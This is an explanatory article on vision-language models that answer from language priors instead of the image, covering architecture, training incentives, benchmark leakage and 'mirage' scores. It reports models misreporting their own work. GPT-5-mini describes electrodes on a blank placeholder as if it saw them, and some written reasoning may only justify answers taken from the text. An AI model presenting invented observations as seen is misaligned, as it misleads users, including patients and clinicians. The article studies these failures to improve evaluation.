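# Vision-language models answering from language priors instead of the image

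## What the image is supposed to contribute to an answer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People give these models photographs, charts and medical scans with questions about them, and developers publish the share of such questions that their models answer correctly. That share can overstate how well the models interpret images, because each model contains a language model trained on enormous amounts of text and can answer some questions correctly from the wording alone.

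For *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) took 60 multiple-choice questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, picking ones that explicitly require interpreting an image. One question came with a chest X-ray that had round, pale spots on it. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini correctly chose option E, which said the spots were ECG electrodes, the stick-on sensors of a heart monitor. Its explanation cited the spots' round shape and superficial position. The researchers then replaced the X-ray with a blank placeholder and asked the same question with the same five options. The model chose E again and still explained its choice in visual terms, describing objects that lay over the skin, were regularly distributed and sat outside the lung tissue, although the placeholder showed no such objects.

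This is one case, chosen for illustration, and the repeated answer has ordinary possible explanations. Felizzi and colleagues think the clinical context in the question probably revealed the answer. They did not check whether the exam questions were in the model's training data, so the model may instead have memorized it. Either way, the X-ray was unnecessary for a question chosen because it was supposed to require one.

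### From pixels to the next word

Most published designs have the three parts defined in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026): a vision encoder, a connector and a pretrained language model, here called the language backbone. The encoder, the connector and the image tokens they produce make up the vision pathway.

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The vision encoder divides this grid into small square patches. An image 448 pixels on a side, divided into patches 14 pixels on a side, has 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 in all, each holding 588 numbers. The encoder, usually a type of neural network called a vision transformer, turns each patch into a list of numbers called features. The features of one patch also depend on the patches around it, so they can represent that a pale spot is round or that a line continues into the next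 patch.

The language backbone cannot use these features directly. It represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The connector translates the encoder's features into lists of the same length, called image tokens. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model for reading brain scans in which this length is 4,096. Its connector joins every four neighbouring visual tokens from the encoder into one, then passes the result through a small two-layer network. Grouping the 1,024 patches above in the same way would leave 256 image tokens.

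What happens next is surprisingly plain. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the image tokens simply go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it in a summary of the architecture. The backbone receives one long sequence, part image and part question, and processes all of it with the same machinery. (Some designs instead add special layers through which the backbone reads the encoder's output, but the purpose is the same.)

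The image contributes to an answer through attention. In each layer of the backbone, each position in the sequence assigns weights to itself and every earlier position. The weights add up to one, and the position takes in a mixture of the information at those positions in proportion to their weights. The token for "spots" in a question can therefore pick up information from the image tokens that cover the spots. The model computes new weights for each input, and nothing in the architecture guarantees the image a minimum share.

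After the last layer, the backbone converts the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution. If $v$ stands for the image tokens, $x$ for the tokens of the question and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the reply, the model computes

$$p(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x, v),$$

selects a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. For the X-ray question, what counts is the probability of "E" against those of "A" to "D" at the point where the model commits itself. An image contributes to an answer only by shifting such probabilities, whether directly or through the reasoning the model writes first.

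### What training rewards

Developers of a typical model first train the language backbone on text. They usually train the vision encoder separately by contrastive learning, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP. *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (2025) places this contrastive training at the start of the usual sequence. It uses many images paired with captions, and pulls the features of each image towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Developers then join the encoder to the backbone. For Qwen3-VL, the successor to the model above, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage of 67 billion tokens that trains only the connector, with the encoder and backbone frozen. The developers then train all three parts together on image-text data, mixing in text-only data to preserve the backbone's language abilities.

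By the time the first image token arrives, then, the backbone is already very good at predicting text from text.

What it learns from there depends on the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a reply of $L$ tokens the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x, v).$$

Each term in the sum is small when the model gave the correct next token a high probability and large when it did not, regardless of whether the prediction came from the image. Show and Tell, an early captioning system that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, already treated captioning as language modelling conditioned on an image. Developers use the image only as a condition and leave its tokens out of what the model has to predict, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains. For image-text examples, *GroundAnything* (2026) restricts the loss to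 the assistant's replies.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 training questions with a certain phrasing have the answer "yes". A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of about 0.20 on these questions (with natural logarithms). Perfect use of the image could reduce that loss to zero. If the answers were split evenly, the loss without the image would be about 0.69, so using the image could reduce it by about three and a half times as much. In general, the image can reduce the average loss by at most the information it carries about the answer beyond what the question already gives, written $I(Y;V \mid X)$. When the question nearly determines the answer, this quantity is small, and training does very little to make the model use the image.

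Long replies further weaken the pressure to use the image, because during training the model predicts each word given all the correct earlier words. Much of a radiology report, for example, can be predicted from its opening and the conventions of such reports, so only some of its words depend on the scan.

Training still rewards models for using images. A caption for an unfamiliar photograph is hard to predict without the photograph, and the early connector stage consists largely of captions and similar descriptions. But this incentive varies from one example to the next, and it is weakest where the model can predict the answer from the text alone. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people misjudge this because they expect models to behave as they would themselves. A person who has not read a large part of the internet looks at the picture to answer a question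 about it, whereas a model trained to predict the next token may rely on the text instead. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not examine the inside of any model to test it.

Many developers later add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and is rewarded if its final answer is right. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that this raises the same worry, because rewarding only correct answers can encourage the model to rely on patterns in the text rather than analyse the image.

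*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes joining separately trained parts as still the most common design, but a growing line of research trains a single model on images and text together from the start. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, call such models native, and the versions they term early-fusion have no separate image encoder. A native model's backbone doesn't go through a phase where it learns from text alone, which could plausibly affect how much the model relies on language priors. But it still learns to predict text, and when a question's wording gives away the answer, relying on the words is still easier than using the image.

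It is unclear how far any of this describes the best-known commercial models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published little about their designs. Outside researchers, including Asadi and colleagues, access these models through programming interfaces, so they can change the inputs and read the outputs but not observe the processing in between. Claims about that processing therefore rest almost entirely on open models, most of which are much smaller.

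### Language priors and misreadings

A language prior is what the model expects the answer to be from the question's wording and its training, without the image. In the notation above, it is roughly $p(y \mid x)$, the next-token distribution without the image. In a medical example from *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a model could answer pneumonia without interpreting the scan, because "productive cough + fever" often accompanies pneumonia in its training data. The prior can also depend on phrasing alone. According to *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), a model can learn that the answer to certain kinds of question in chest X-ray datasets is almost always "yes".

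Priors can be useful. A doctor who hears about a cough and a fever also expects pneumonia, and is a better doctor for it. But if a model answers from its prior when the question was meant to depend on the image, it will be wrong in exactly the cases where the image shows something unexpected.

Misperception is a different failure, in which the image influences the answer but the model misreads it. For example, the model may take a shadow for a lesion or merge two lines that run close together. Both failures can produce the same answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses two pictures of an ostrich, one normal and one edited to have three legs, with the question of how many legs the animal has. If a model answers "two" to the edited picture, that answer alone can't show whether the model relied on what it has learned about birds or blurred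 the extra leg into its neighbour.

Varying the image while keeping the question fixed helps show whether the image affects the answer. If the reply changes with the image, even inaccurately, the image is having some effect. If the reply is "two" for a normal bird, a bird edited to have three legs, and a blank square, the model is probably relying on the words of the question. Even then, the encoder may have lost the third leg, and the prior may have supplied the missing detail. Zhou and colleagues reserve the term "visual ignorance" for cases where the model represents the relevant detail internally but the detail doesn't determine the answer. A sharper encoder might fix misperception, but it would do little for a model that already has the right information and still answers from its language prior.

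### Four expectations

The design suggests a simple account of what the vision pathway contributes: the encoder extracts what is in the image, the connector passes it on, and the backbone reasons about it and answers. Developers seldom state this account outright, but they imply it in how they present scores and reasoning. The most explicit statements of it come from researchers who doubt it. The account amounts to four testable expectations.

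1. A high score on image questions shows that the model sees. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, observe that people often read benchmark accuracy this way, although a model can also answer from the finding that the question names. The expectation is in trouble if models score well without the images, and Asadi and colleagues went as far as building a text-only model that topped a chest X-ray benchmark.

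2. The model notices when an image is missing. If someone asks about a scan and forgets to attach it, the reply should point this out and ask for the scan, which is what Asadi and colleagues expect of a model that bases its answers on its input. A confident description of a scan that nobody sent is the clearest way to fail.

3. Information that the encoder holds reaches the answer. Attention makes this possible for every image token but guarantees it for none. Zhou and colleagues separate the two halves of the claim: whether visual information is available inside the model, and whether it influences the output. Researchers can test the first by training a small classifier on the model's internal numbers, and the second by altering those numbers and watching the answer.

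4. The written reasoning reports what the model saw. Many current models write out intermediate steps, and phrases such as "the image shows" invite the reader to treat these as observations. But the reasoning comes out of the same next-token process as the answer, and it has language priors of its own. Zafar and colleagues ask whether such explanations reflect visual analysis or merely justify an answer that the model got from the text.

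A model can meet some of these expectations and fail others. It might reliably ask for a missing scan but make little use of the scan once it is provided. It might also read the scan correctly but give an explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer. GPT-5-mini's reply about the electrodes is evidence mainly about the first and fourth expectations. It is weaker evidence about the second, because the request still included an image, though a blank one. It doesn't test the third, because a blank placeholder gives the encoder nothing to pass on.

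## How the text of a question can give away its answer

GPT-5-mini may have picked "ECG electrodes" without the X-ray because the clinical details pointed to that answer, or because the question was in its training data. Text can also lead to a correct answer in several other ways. They are worth telling apart because they need different fixes and because a person reading the questions one at a time would notice only some of them.

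### Routes to a correct answer

Questions that begin the same way often have the same answer. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in VQA, a 2015 dataset of questions about photographs, "2" is the correct answer to 39% of questions that begin "How many", and "tennis" is correct for 41% of those that begin "What sport is". A model that has learned these frequencies can answer 39% of the "How many" questions correctly without using the image.

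The wording of a question can also reveal what a picture shows. The people who wrote VQA's questions could see the photographs, so they rarely asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about a picture without one. When a question begins "Is there a clock", the answer is "yes" 98% of the time. For questions that begin "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest is correct 87% of the time.

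In a multiple-choice question, the wrong options may be implausible enough to rule out without the image. If the options for the heart rate on an ECG are 4, 75, 900 and 3,000 beats per minute, a model can pick 75 without seeing the ECG. The clues can also be less obvious. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the open model Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a five-option task about volume that had a fixed layout, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

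In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) hid the questions in PoVisLE, their benchmark on Polish culture and language, and gave models only the images and answer options. Four models in six configurations still chose the right option for 39.50% to 55.99% of the questions, compared with 45.26% to 65.94% when they also had the question. Random guessing would have scored 0.38%, because a model had to choose the right option in every rotation of the list. The models scored this well even though the team had already replaced weak wrong options in questions that models found too easy. When the team restored the question and removed the image, accuracy fell to between 4.35% and 29.08%, so models need the image to use much of what these options give away. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a cleaner check, which hides both the image and the question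 and asks the model for the most plausible option.

Other questions ask about things that hardly vary. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from the usual height of refrigerators. If models can answer a benchmark's questions from world knowledge, larger language models should do better on it without visual input. They found this pattern on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions from many disciplines, where accuracy without visual input rises with the size of the language backbone. On VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos of rooms, that accuracy stays flat.

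Question writers also leave patterns in the text that knowledge of the world would not predict. Many benchmarks build questions from templates, such as "Which is closer to the camera, the books or the chair?" In CV-Bench, which uses such templates, Brown and colleagues found that books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that offer them as an option, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42. MM-UPD tests whether models notice that a question has no valid answer, and its designers made the unanswerable questions by deleting options or using standard phrasings. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that in one part of MM-UPD, a probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal numbers) could perfectly separate answerable from unanswerable questions using only the question text. Asadi and colleagues add that language models, which now write many benchmark questions,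 introduce their own biases that people do not spot by reading.

Finally, a model may have been trained on the test item itself. VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, draws on MedPix, a free online database of medical cases. A model trained on one of those cases could answer "Is there a fracture?" about it from memory. Outsiders can rarely check for this because they don't have the training data.

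Asadi and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Pro questions from MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and MedXpertQA-MM, a medical one, without the images. The model's accuracy rose when they added a sentence naming the benchmark. They infer that models have learned the benchmarks' patterns from public training sets and leaked test items. This is plausible, since the added sentence contains nothing about any particular question. But the result does not show how much of the gain comes from memorized answers and how much from familiarity with the benchmark's style, and a name like MicroVQA also gives a clue to the subject. The standard prompts in their other no-image tests already name the benchmark, so those scores probably include some of this boost.

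### What leaks do to a score

Suppose that 40 of 100 four-option questions give themselves away, by whatever route, and that a model guesses at random on the other 60. It gets the 40 right plus a quarter of the 60, which is 15, so its expected score is 55%. If a share $g$ of the questions give themselves away and each has $k$ options, the expected no-image accuracy is

$$g + \frac{1-g}{k}.$$

A no-image accuracy of 55% includes some lucky guesses, so it doesn't mean that 55% of the questions leak their answers. Running the formula backwards gives 40%, but that estimate may also be wrong, because the text can rule out some options without revealing the answer. A model that ruled out two of the four options on every question and guessed between the other two would score 50%, even though no question gave its answer away completely.

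### Visual question answering from 2015 to 2017

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, told the workers who wrote the dataset's 614,163 questions about photographs to try to stump a "smart robot" and to ask only questions that require the image. The answers were still lopsided, with "yes" making up 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions and "2" making up 26.04% of the numerical answers.

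They then trained small neural networks to choose among the 1,000 most frequent answers. The best network that received only the question scored 50.39%, and adding the image raised this to 57.75%. On "How many" questions, accuracy was lower with the image (40.33%) than without it (43.78%).

People who saw only the question scored 40.81%, lower than the blind network, and 83.30% when they also saw the photograph. Without the photograph they had only common sense, whereas the network had also learned how the people behind the dataset ask and answer questions, because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of answered questions from the same source.

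Goyal and colleagues tried to keep models from answering from the question's text alone by pairing images. For each question, they showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The workers found none for 22% of the questions, which can happen when a question asks the color of a banana and all the bananas shown are yellow. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. In the resulting dataset, VQA v2, most questions have two similar photographs with different answers. A model that sees only the question gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

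To keep a question from giving away its answer, a dataset has to pair the same question with images that have different answers. Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the dataset would not be enough, because "Is there a clock" would still predict "yes". Pairing raises $I(Y;V \mid X)$, the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $Y$ beyond what the question $X$ already gives.

A blind model trained on the original data scored 48.21% on the original questions and 41.40% on the balanced ones. Training it on the full balanced dataset raised the second score to 43.01%. The drop is modest because a blind model can still get one photograph of each pair right. Comparing the two answers within a pair is more revealing. One model that received the images and was trained on the original data gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%.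 After training on the balanced data, it relied on the image a little more, giving identical answers in 49.4% of pairs and getting both right in 17.7%.

VQA v2's training and test questions still shared the same answer frequencies, so a model could learn them in training and use them in the test. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues therefore reshuffled both versions of the dataset to create VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, and put each group into either training or test. "Tennis" became the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions in training, and "skiing" in the test. The table gives accuracy in percent for their blind model and for the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, which uses the image. Each model was retrained for each dataset.

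| Dataset | Question only | Question and image |
|---|---|---|
| VQA (first version) | 48.23 | 60.97 |
| VQA-CP v1 | 20.16 | 34.39 |
| VQA v2 | 43.01 | 59.71 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 15.95 | 36.33 |

The blind model lost more than half its score on both versions, as expected. The model with the image lost more than 20 points on both, although the photographs were of the same kind as before. Agrawal and colleagues take this as evidence that such models rely heavily on language priors, and the size of the drop supports this view. But the test is also harsh, because the correct answers are ones that a model has almost never seen with that type of question. Even a model that recognizes the skis has to override what it learned about the usual answers to "What sport" questions. The drop reflects this difficulty as well as failure to use the image.

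Neither repair fully suits current models. VQA-CP controls the priors that a model learns from one training set, but a current language backbone has also learned priors from a great deal of other text. Many researchers now test models with the image removed. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), for example, describes a benchmark that does not use paired photographs. Its designers generated questions from the images, then checked on six open models that accuracy fell when the images were removed.

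### How much current benchmarks leak

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 18 widely used benchmarks with 23,250 questions in total. They gave each question, without its image, to five models from different companies, mostly small and cheap ones such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5. They sampled eight responses from each model and defined the question's text-only accuracy as the share of these 40 responses that were correct.

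They needed the repetition because a single correct answer to a four-option question may be luck. They classed a question as answerable from text if its text-only accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. If all 40 responses were independent random guesses, fewer than one four-option question in 5,000 would pass. But real responses aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat the same answer and different models often choose the same one. Some questions will therefore have passed because the models made the same guess and it happened to be right.

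The highest average was 66.7%, on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about school science diagrams. With four options per question, a model would get that score if it could answer about 56% of the questions from the text alone and guessed the rest. The average on MMMU, which is supposed to require expert knowledge, was 51.2%. Across all 18 benchmarks, 9,465 questions (40.7%) passed the threshold, and Yuan and colleagues removed them from their own collection.

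They trace these leaks to wording or answer options that hint at the answer, and to world knowledge. Their method doesn't separate the two. It also can't rule out memorization, because AI2D dates from 2016 and its questions have had a decade to spread online.

Leaks on this scale can be avoided, at least for a while. Kołos and colleagues reworded or dropped PoVisLE questions that models could answer from the text alone, and took nearly 30% of the images from their annotators' private collections. Without images, the models they tested scored between 48.32% and 54.20% on the yes/no questions, about the same as random guessing.

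### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

These audits measure how well existing models answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer if it were trained to use the text alone. They used the benchmark from *ReXVQA* (2025), which has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. The questions cover, among other things, whether a finding is present and where it is.

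The researchers built their "super-guesser" by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's public training set, with the images removed. They then tested it on questions they had held back. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

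A model that had no way of receiving images beat every frontier vision-language model in a comparison on questions about X-rays, including some that were probably at least a hundred times its size. It also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of the explanations it wrote for its answers were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations.

The comparison with radiologists is less dramatic than it sounds. The human scores probably come from the reader study published with ReXVQA, in which three radiology residents (doctors still in specialist training) worked through 200 cases, and the best scored 77.27%. Unlike the model, the residents had not first studied 100,000 solved ReXVQA questions. The blind network of 2015 had the same kind of advantage over people guessing without the photograph, but the residents could see the X-rays and still scored lower than the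 model.

As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the frontier models lacked that preparation too. So the super-guesser shows that ReXVQA's questions give away a great deal to a model that has learned their style, but not that GPT-5 or Gemini answers them in the same way. The super-guesser would score the same even if those models were reading the X-rays, badly or well.

The result matters more for models whose developers do train them on questions resembling the test. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates but about different rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. Patterns in the text could therefore account for most of the gain, which a developer who saw only the scores with video could easily mistake for a much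 better understanding of space.

### Training on the test set to find leaks

Designers would ideally check a benchmark for text patterns that give away answers before releasing it. But many benchmarks have no separate training set for teaching a model to guess from those patterns, so Brown and colleagues propose using the test set itself. They split the questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions, options and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test part once, so every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. Subtracting the score the same model gets without this training gives an estimate of how much it learned from patterns in the benchmark.

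The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, a text-only model with about 7 billion parameters. (They computed the changes before rounding.)

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains were built from templates. MMMU's questions had almost no patterns to learn, yet OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models can answer MMMU questions without the images mainly because of what they know from pretraining. That would include any MMMU questions GPT-4o had memorized, which this method can't distinguish from ordinary knowledge.

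Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 without images on MMStar, whose designers selected its questions to require vision, and 25.5 on the multiple-choice half of VSI-Bench. Both scores are about what guessing would give, so both benchmarks would have passed an ordinary no-image test. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. A benchmark can therefore pass a no-image test today and still contain questions that a later model, trained on similar ones, can answer from the text alone.

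The procedure also gives each question its own score, so designers can rewrite or drop the worst ones. Scoring the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench took only about 36 minutes on one GPU. The results are somewhat noisy. The gain on CV-Bench varied between about 13 and 18 points from run to run, and the result for MMMU depends on the scoring method. The −0.7 is based on the probability that the model gave to the correct option, while counting correct answers gives +5.4.

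A small gain is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean, since a stronger text-only model might gain more. Text-only models also can't detect leaks in the images. *From Knowing to Abstaining* describes such a leak in TUBench, another test of whether models recognize unanswerable questions. The designers had masked portions of the images in one part of the test, and the traces of the masking allowed a probe to separate the unanswerable questions perfectly without using their text.

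## How much of a benchmark score survives when the image is removed

Text-only models can reveal leaks in a benchmark, but they can't show how much a particular vision-language model benefits from them. To measure that, researchers test the model on the same questions with and without the images. Let $a_1$ be its accuracy with the images and $a_0$ its accuracy without them, called its no-image accuracy. The gain from the image is $a_1 - a_0$. Asadi and colleagues also compute the ratio $a_0/a_1$, which they call the mirage score. A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without has a gain of 20 points and a mirage score of 0.75. A model that scores 40% with images and 30% without has the same mirage score but half the gain.

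They calculated mirage scores for Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks: VQA-RAD, MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM, MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU), and two video question sets. For the no-image runs, they removed the images or video frames and kept the prompts the same. The VQA-RAD prompt, for instance, still included statements that the model had a radiology image and should base its answer on the visual evidence.

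On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the image. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top. Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model on every benchmark, no-image accuracy was larger than the gain from adding the image, which means every mirage score was above 0.5.

### GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro

Without the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, or 47.9%. With them, it scored 76.0%, a gain of 28.1 points. Its mirage score, the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, is 0.63.

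Some of those 829 answers were lucky guesses, which the mirage score counts as accuracy that survived the removal. With four options per question the guessing rate $c$ is 25%, and subtracting it from both scores gives a fairer ratio:

$$\frac{a_0 - c}{a_1 - c} = \frac{47.9 - 25}{76.0 - 25} \approx 0.45.$$

So GPT-5.1 kept a little under half of its above-chance score when the image was removed. Asadi and colleagues don't correct for guessing, and this correction is rough because models seldom guess evenly among the options.

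The corrected ratio also depends on the number of options. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as a four-option test, but *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) expanded most questions to ten options and kept a four-option version only for comparison. Random choice scores 12.8% on the ten-option version, which would put the corrected ratio at 0.56. The official MMMU-Pro score averages the ten-option test with a harder version, in which the model has to read the whole question from a screenshot or photo. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options, 54.0% with ten and 49.7% on the screenshot version.

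Asadi and colleagues at one point call the with-image scores "reported", although according to their methods section they ran the models with images themselves. If the 76.0% with-image score is an official one, it comes from a harder test than the 47.9% score without images, and the mirage score of 0.63 is too high.

The paper includes enough counts to repeat the calculation for three models on three benchmarks. The last two columns below are not in the paper, and the correction assumes four answer options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two benchmarks.

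| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
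| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The nine mirage scores average 0.63, or 0.47 after the correction. Two of them are below 0.5, which contradicts the claim that no-image accuracy always exceeded the gain. The counts come from a later part of the study, so they may be from a separate run with somewhat different results. Even so, the 70–80% is probably best treated as a rough figure.

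On all three benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro scored higher than its predecessor with the images and lower without them. It may have made better use of the images. It may also have pointed out more often that the image was missing, which would lower its no-image accuracy even if its use of images had not changed.

### Guessing and the format of the question

On yes/no questions, guessing alone almost guarantees that no-image accuracy exceeds the gain from adding the image. A model that guesses gets about 50% without the image, so the image can add at most about 50 points. A model that learned nothing from the text would have a mirage score of 0.5 if it read every image perfectly, and 0.63 if it scored 80% with the images. All 430 of the VQA-RAD questions that Asadi and colleagues used are yes/no questions, so a high mirage score there is weak evidence of anything. With four options, guessing gets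 about 25%, so no-image accuracy also exceeds the gain for any model that scores below 50% with the images.

Vision-language models answer few open-ended questions correctly without the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, with and without the images. Removing the images lowered average accuracy from 89% to 12% on DocVQA, which asks for information in scanned documents, and from 84% to 9% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. Nearly all the questions in these two benchmarks are open-ended. Accuracy fell much less on the multiple-choice benchmarks, from 60% to 57% on MicroVQA and from 43% to 41% on MedXpertQA-MM.

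The questions differ in more than format, since nobody can work out the total on an invoice from general knowledge. The averages are also rough because Ahmed and colleagues limited the length of replies, which cut some off, and excluded empty replies, which GPT-5.5 gave to 79% of the questions without images.

A newer model can also lose nearly all its accuracy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 open-ended questions about things people infer at a glance from a picture or video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6-astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, a mirage score of 0.12. It tried each question three times without the image or video and got 67 right at least once but only 4 right every time, so most of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Many of the questions it guessed correctly had only two plausible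 answers, such as which side of a hockey player the puck passed on.

That 6.6% probably understates how much the text reveals about the answers, because the no-image prompt told the model not to guess. Asadi and colleagues instead required an answer to every multiple-choice question. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the difference in their results doesn't show that GPT-6-astra depends on images more than GPT-5.1 did.

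Averages can also hide large differences within one benchmark. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, removing the images barely changed scores on some tasks but lowered them by up to 60 points on others. Many of the scores that barely changed came from a model repeating a single answer that happened to be common in that task.

### A question the model could answer without the image

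A model that can answer a question correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. GPT-5-mini identified the ECG electrodes with and without the X-ray, but it may have used the X-ray when it was provided.

Each question falls into one of four groups:

| | Right with the image | Wrong with the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without the image** | The text was enough, or the model was lucky. It may or may not have used the image as well. | The image misled the model, or the answer without it was lucky. |
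| **Wrong without the image** | The image probably helped, though luck is possible. | The model may have misread the image, ignored it, or lacked the knowledge to use it. |

When a model answers a question correctly both with and without the image, the scores don't show whether it used the image when it had one. Suppose two models can each answer half of a benchmark's questions from the text alone. One uses the image only when the text isn't enough, while the other bases every answer on the image whenever there is one. If both read images perfectly, both score 100% with the images and 50% without, and both have a mirage score of 0.5. Their answers would differ only on unusual images that contradict what the text suggests.

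The gain also isn't necessarily the number of questions on which the image mattered. GPT-5.1 got about 1,315 MMMU-Pro questions right with the images and 829 without, a difference of 486, but the images may have corrected more answers than that while spoiling others. The number of questions it got right only with the images could be anywhere from 486 to 901. If it was 901, the model also got 415 right only without them. Finding the actual number would require the results for each question, and repeated runs to separate real changes from luck.

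Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. Yet they also describe a model's average mirage score as its overall dependence on answering without visual input, which goes further than the measurement allows. A high score reveals a serious flaw in the benchmark, which would not have detected a model that ignored the images, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answers.

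The same ambiguity affects tasks with numerical answers. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), which asks models for estimates about objects in photographs, points out that a correct estimate may come from knowing what such objects are usually like. On its set of everyday photographs, no open vision-language model given the image did better than ChatGPT 5.5 without it. This doesn't show that the open models ignored the photographs, since a model can use the image and still estimate badly.

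In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) compared both the answers and the wording of a model's replies with and without the image. They labelled a reply to an image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in much the same words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it needed an image when it had none. They excluded cases where the model described an imaginary image but replied differently once it had the real one, because the change could mean either that it had used the image or only that the input was different.

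When a model gives the same answer with and without the image, matching wording is stronger evidence that it ignored the image than the matching answer alone. The wording can still match when the model does use the image, because an accurate description of a typical chest X-ray resembles a guess at what one shows. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore call their label a proxy. Zhou and colleagues instead blur the image in steps and check whether the answer stays the same throughout, which makes a chance match less likely.

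### Telling the model to guess

In the no-image runs used for the mirage scores, Asadi and colleagues did not tell the models that the image was missing. They call this mirage mode. They compared it with guess mode, in which they kept the same questions and options but added two sentences to GPT-5.1's instructions to tell it that the image was missing and ask for its best guess with a written reason.

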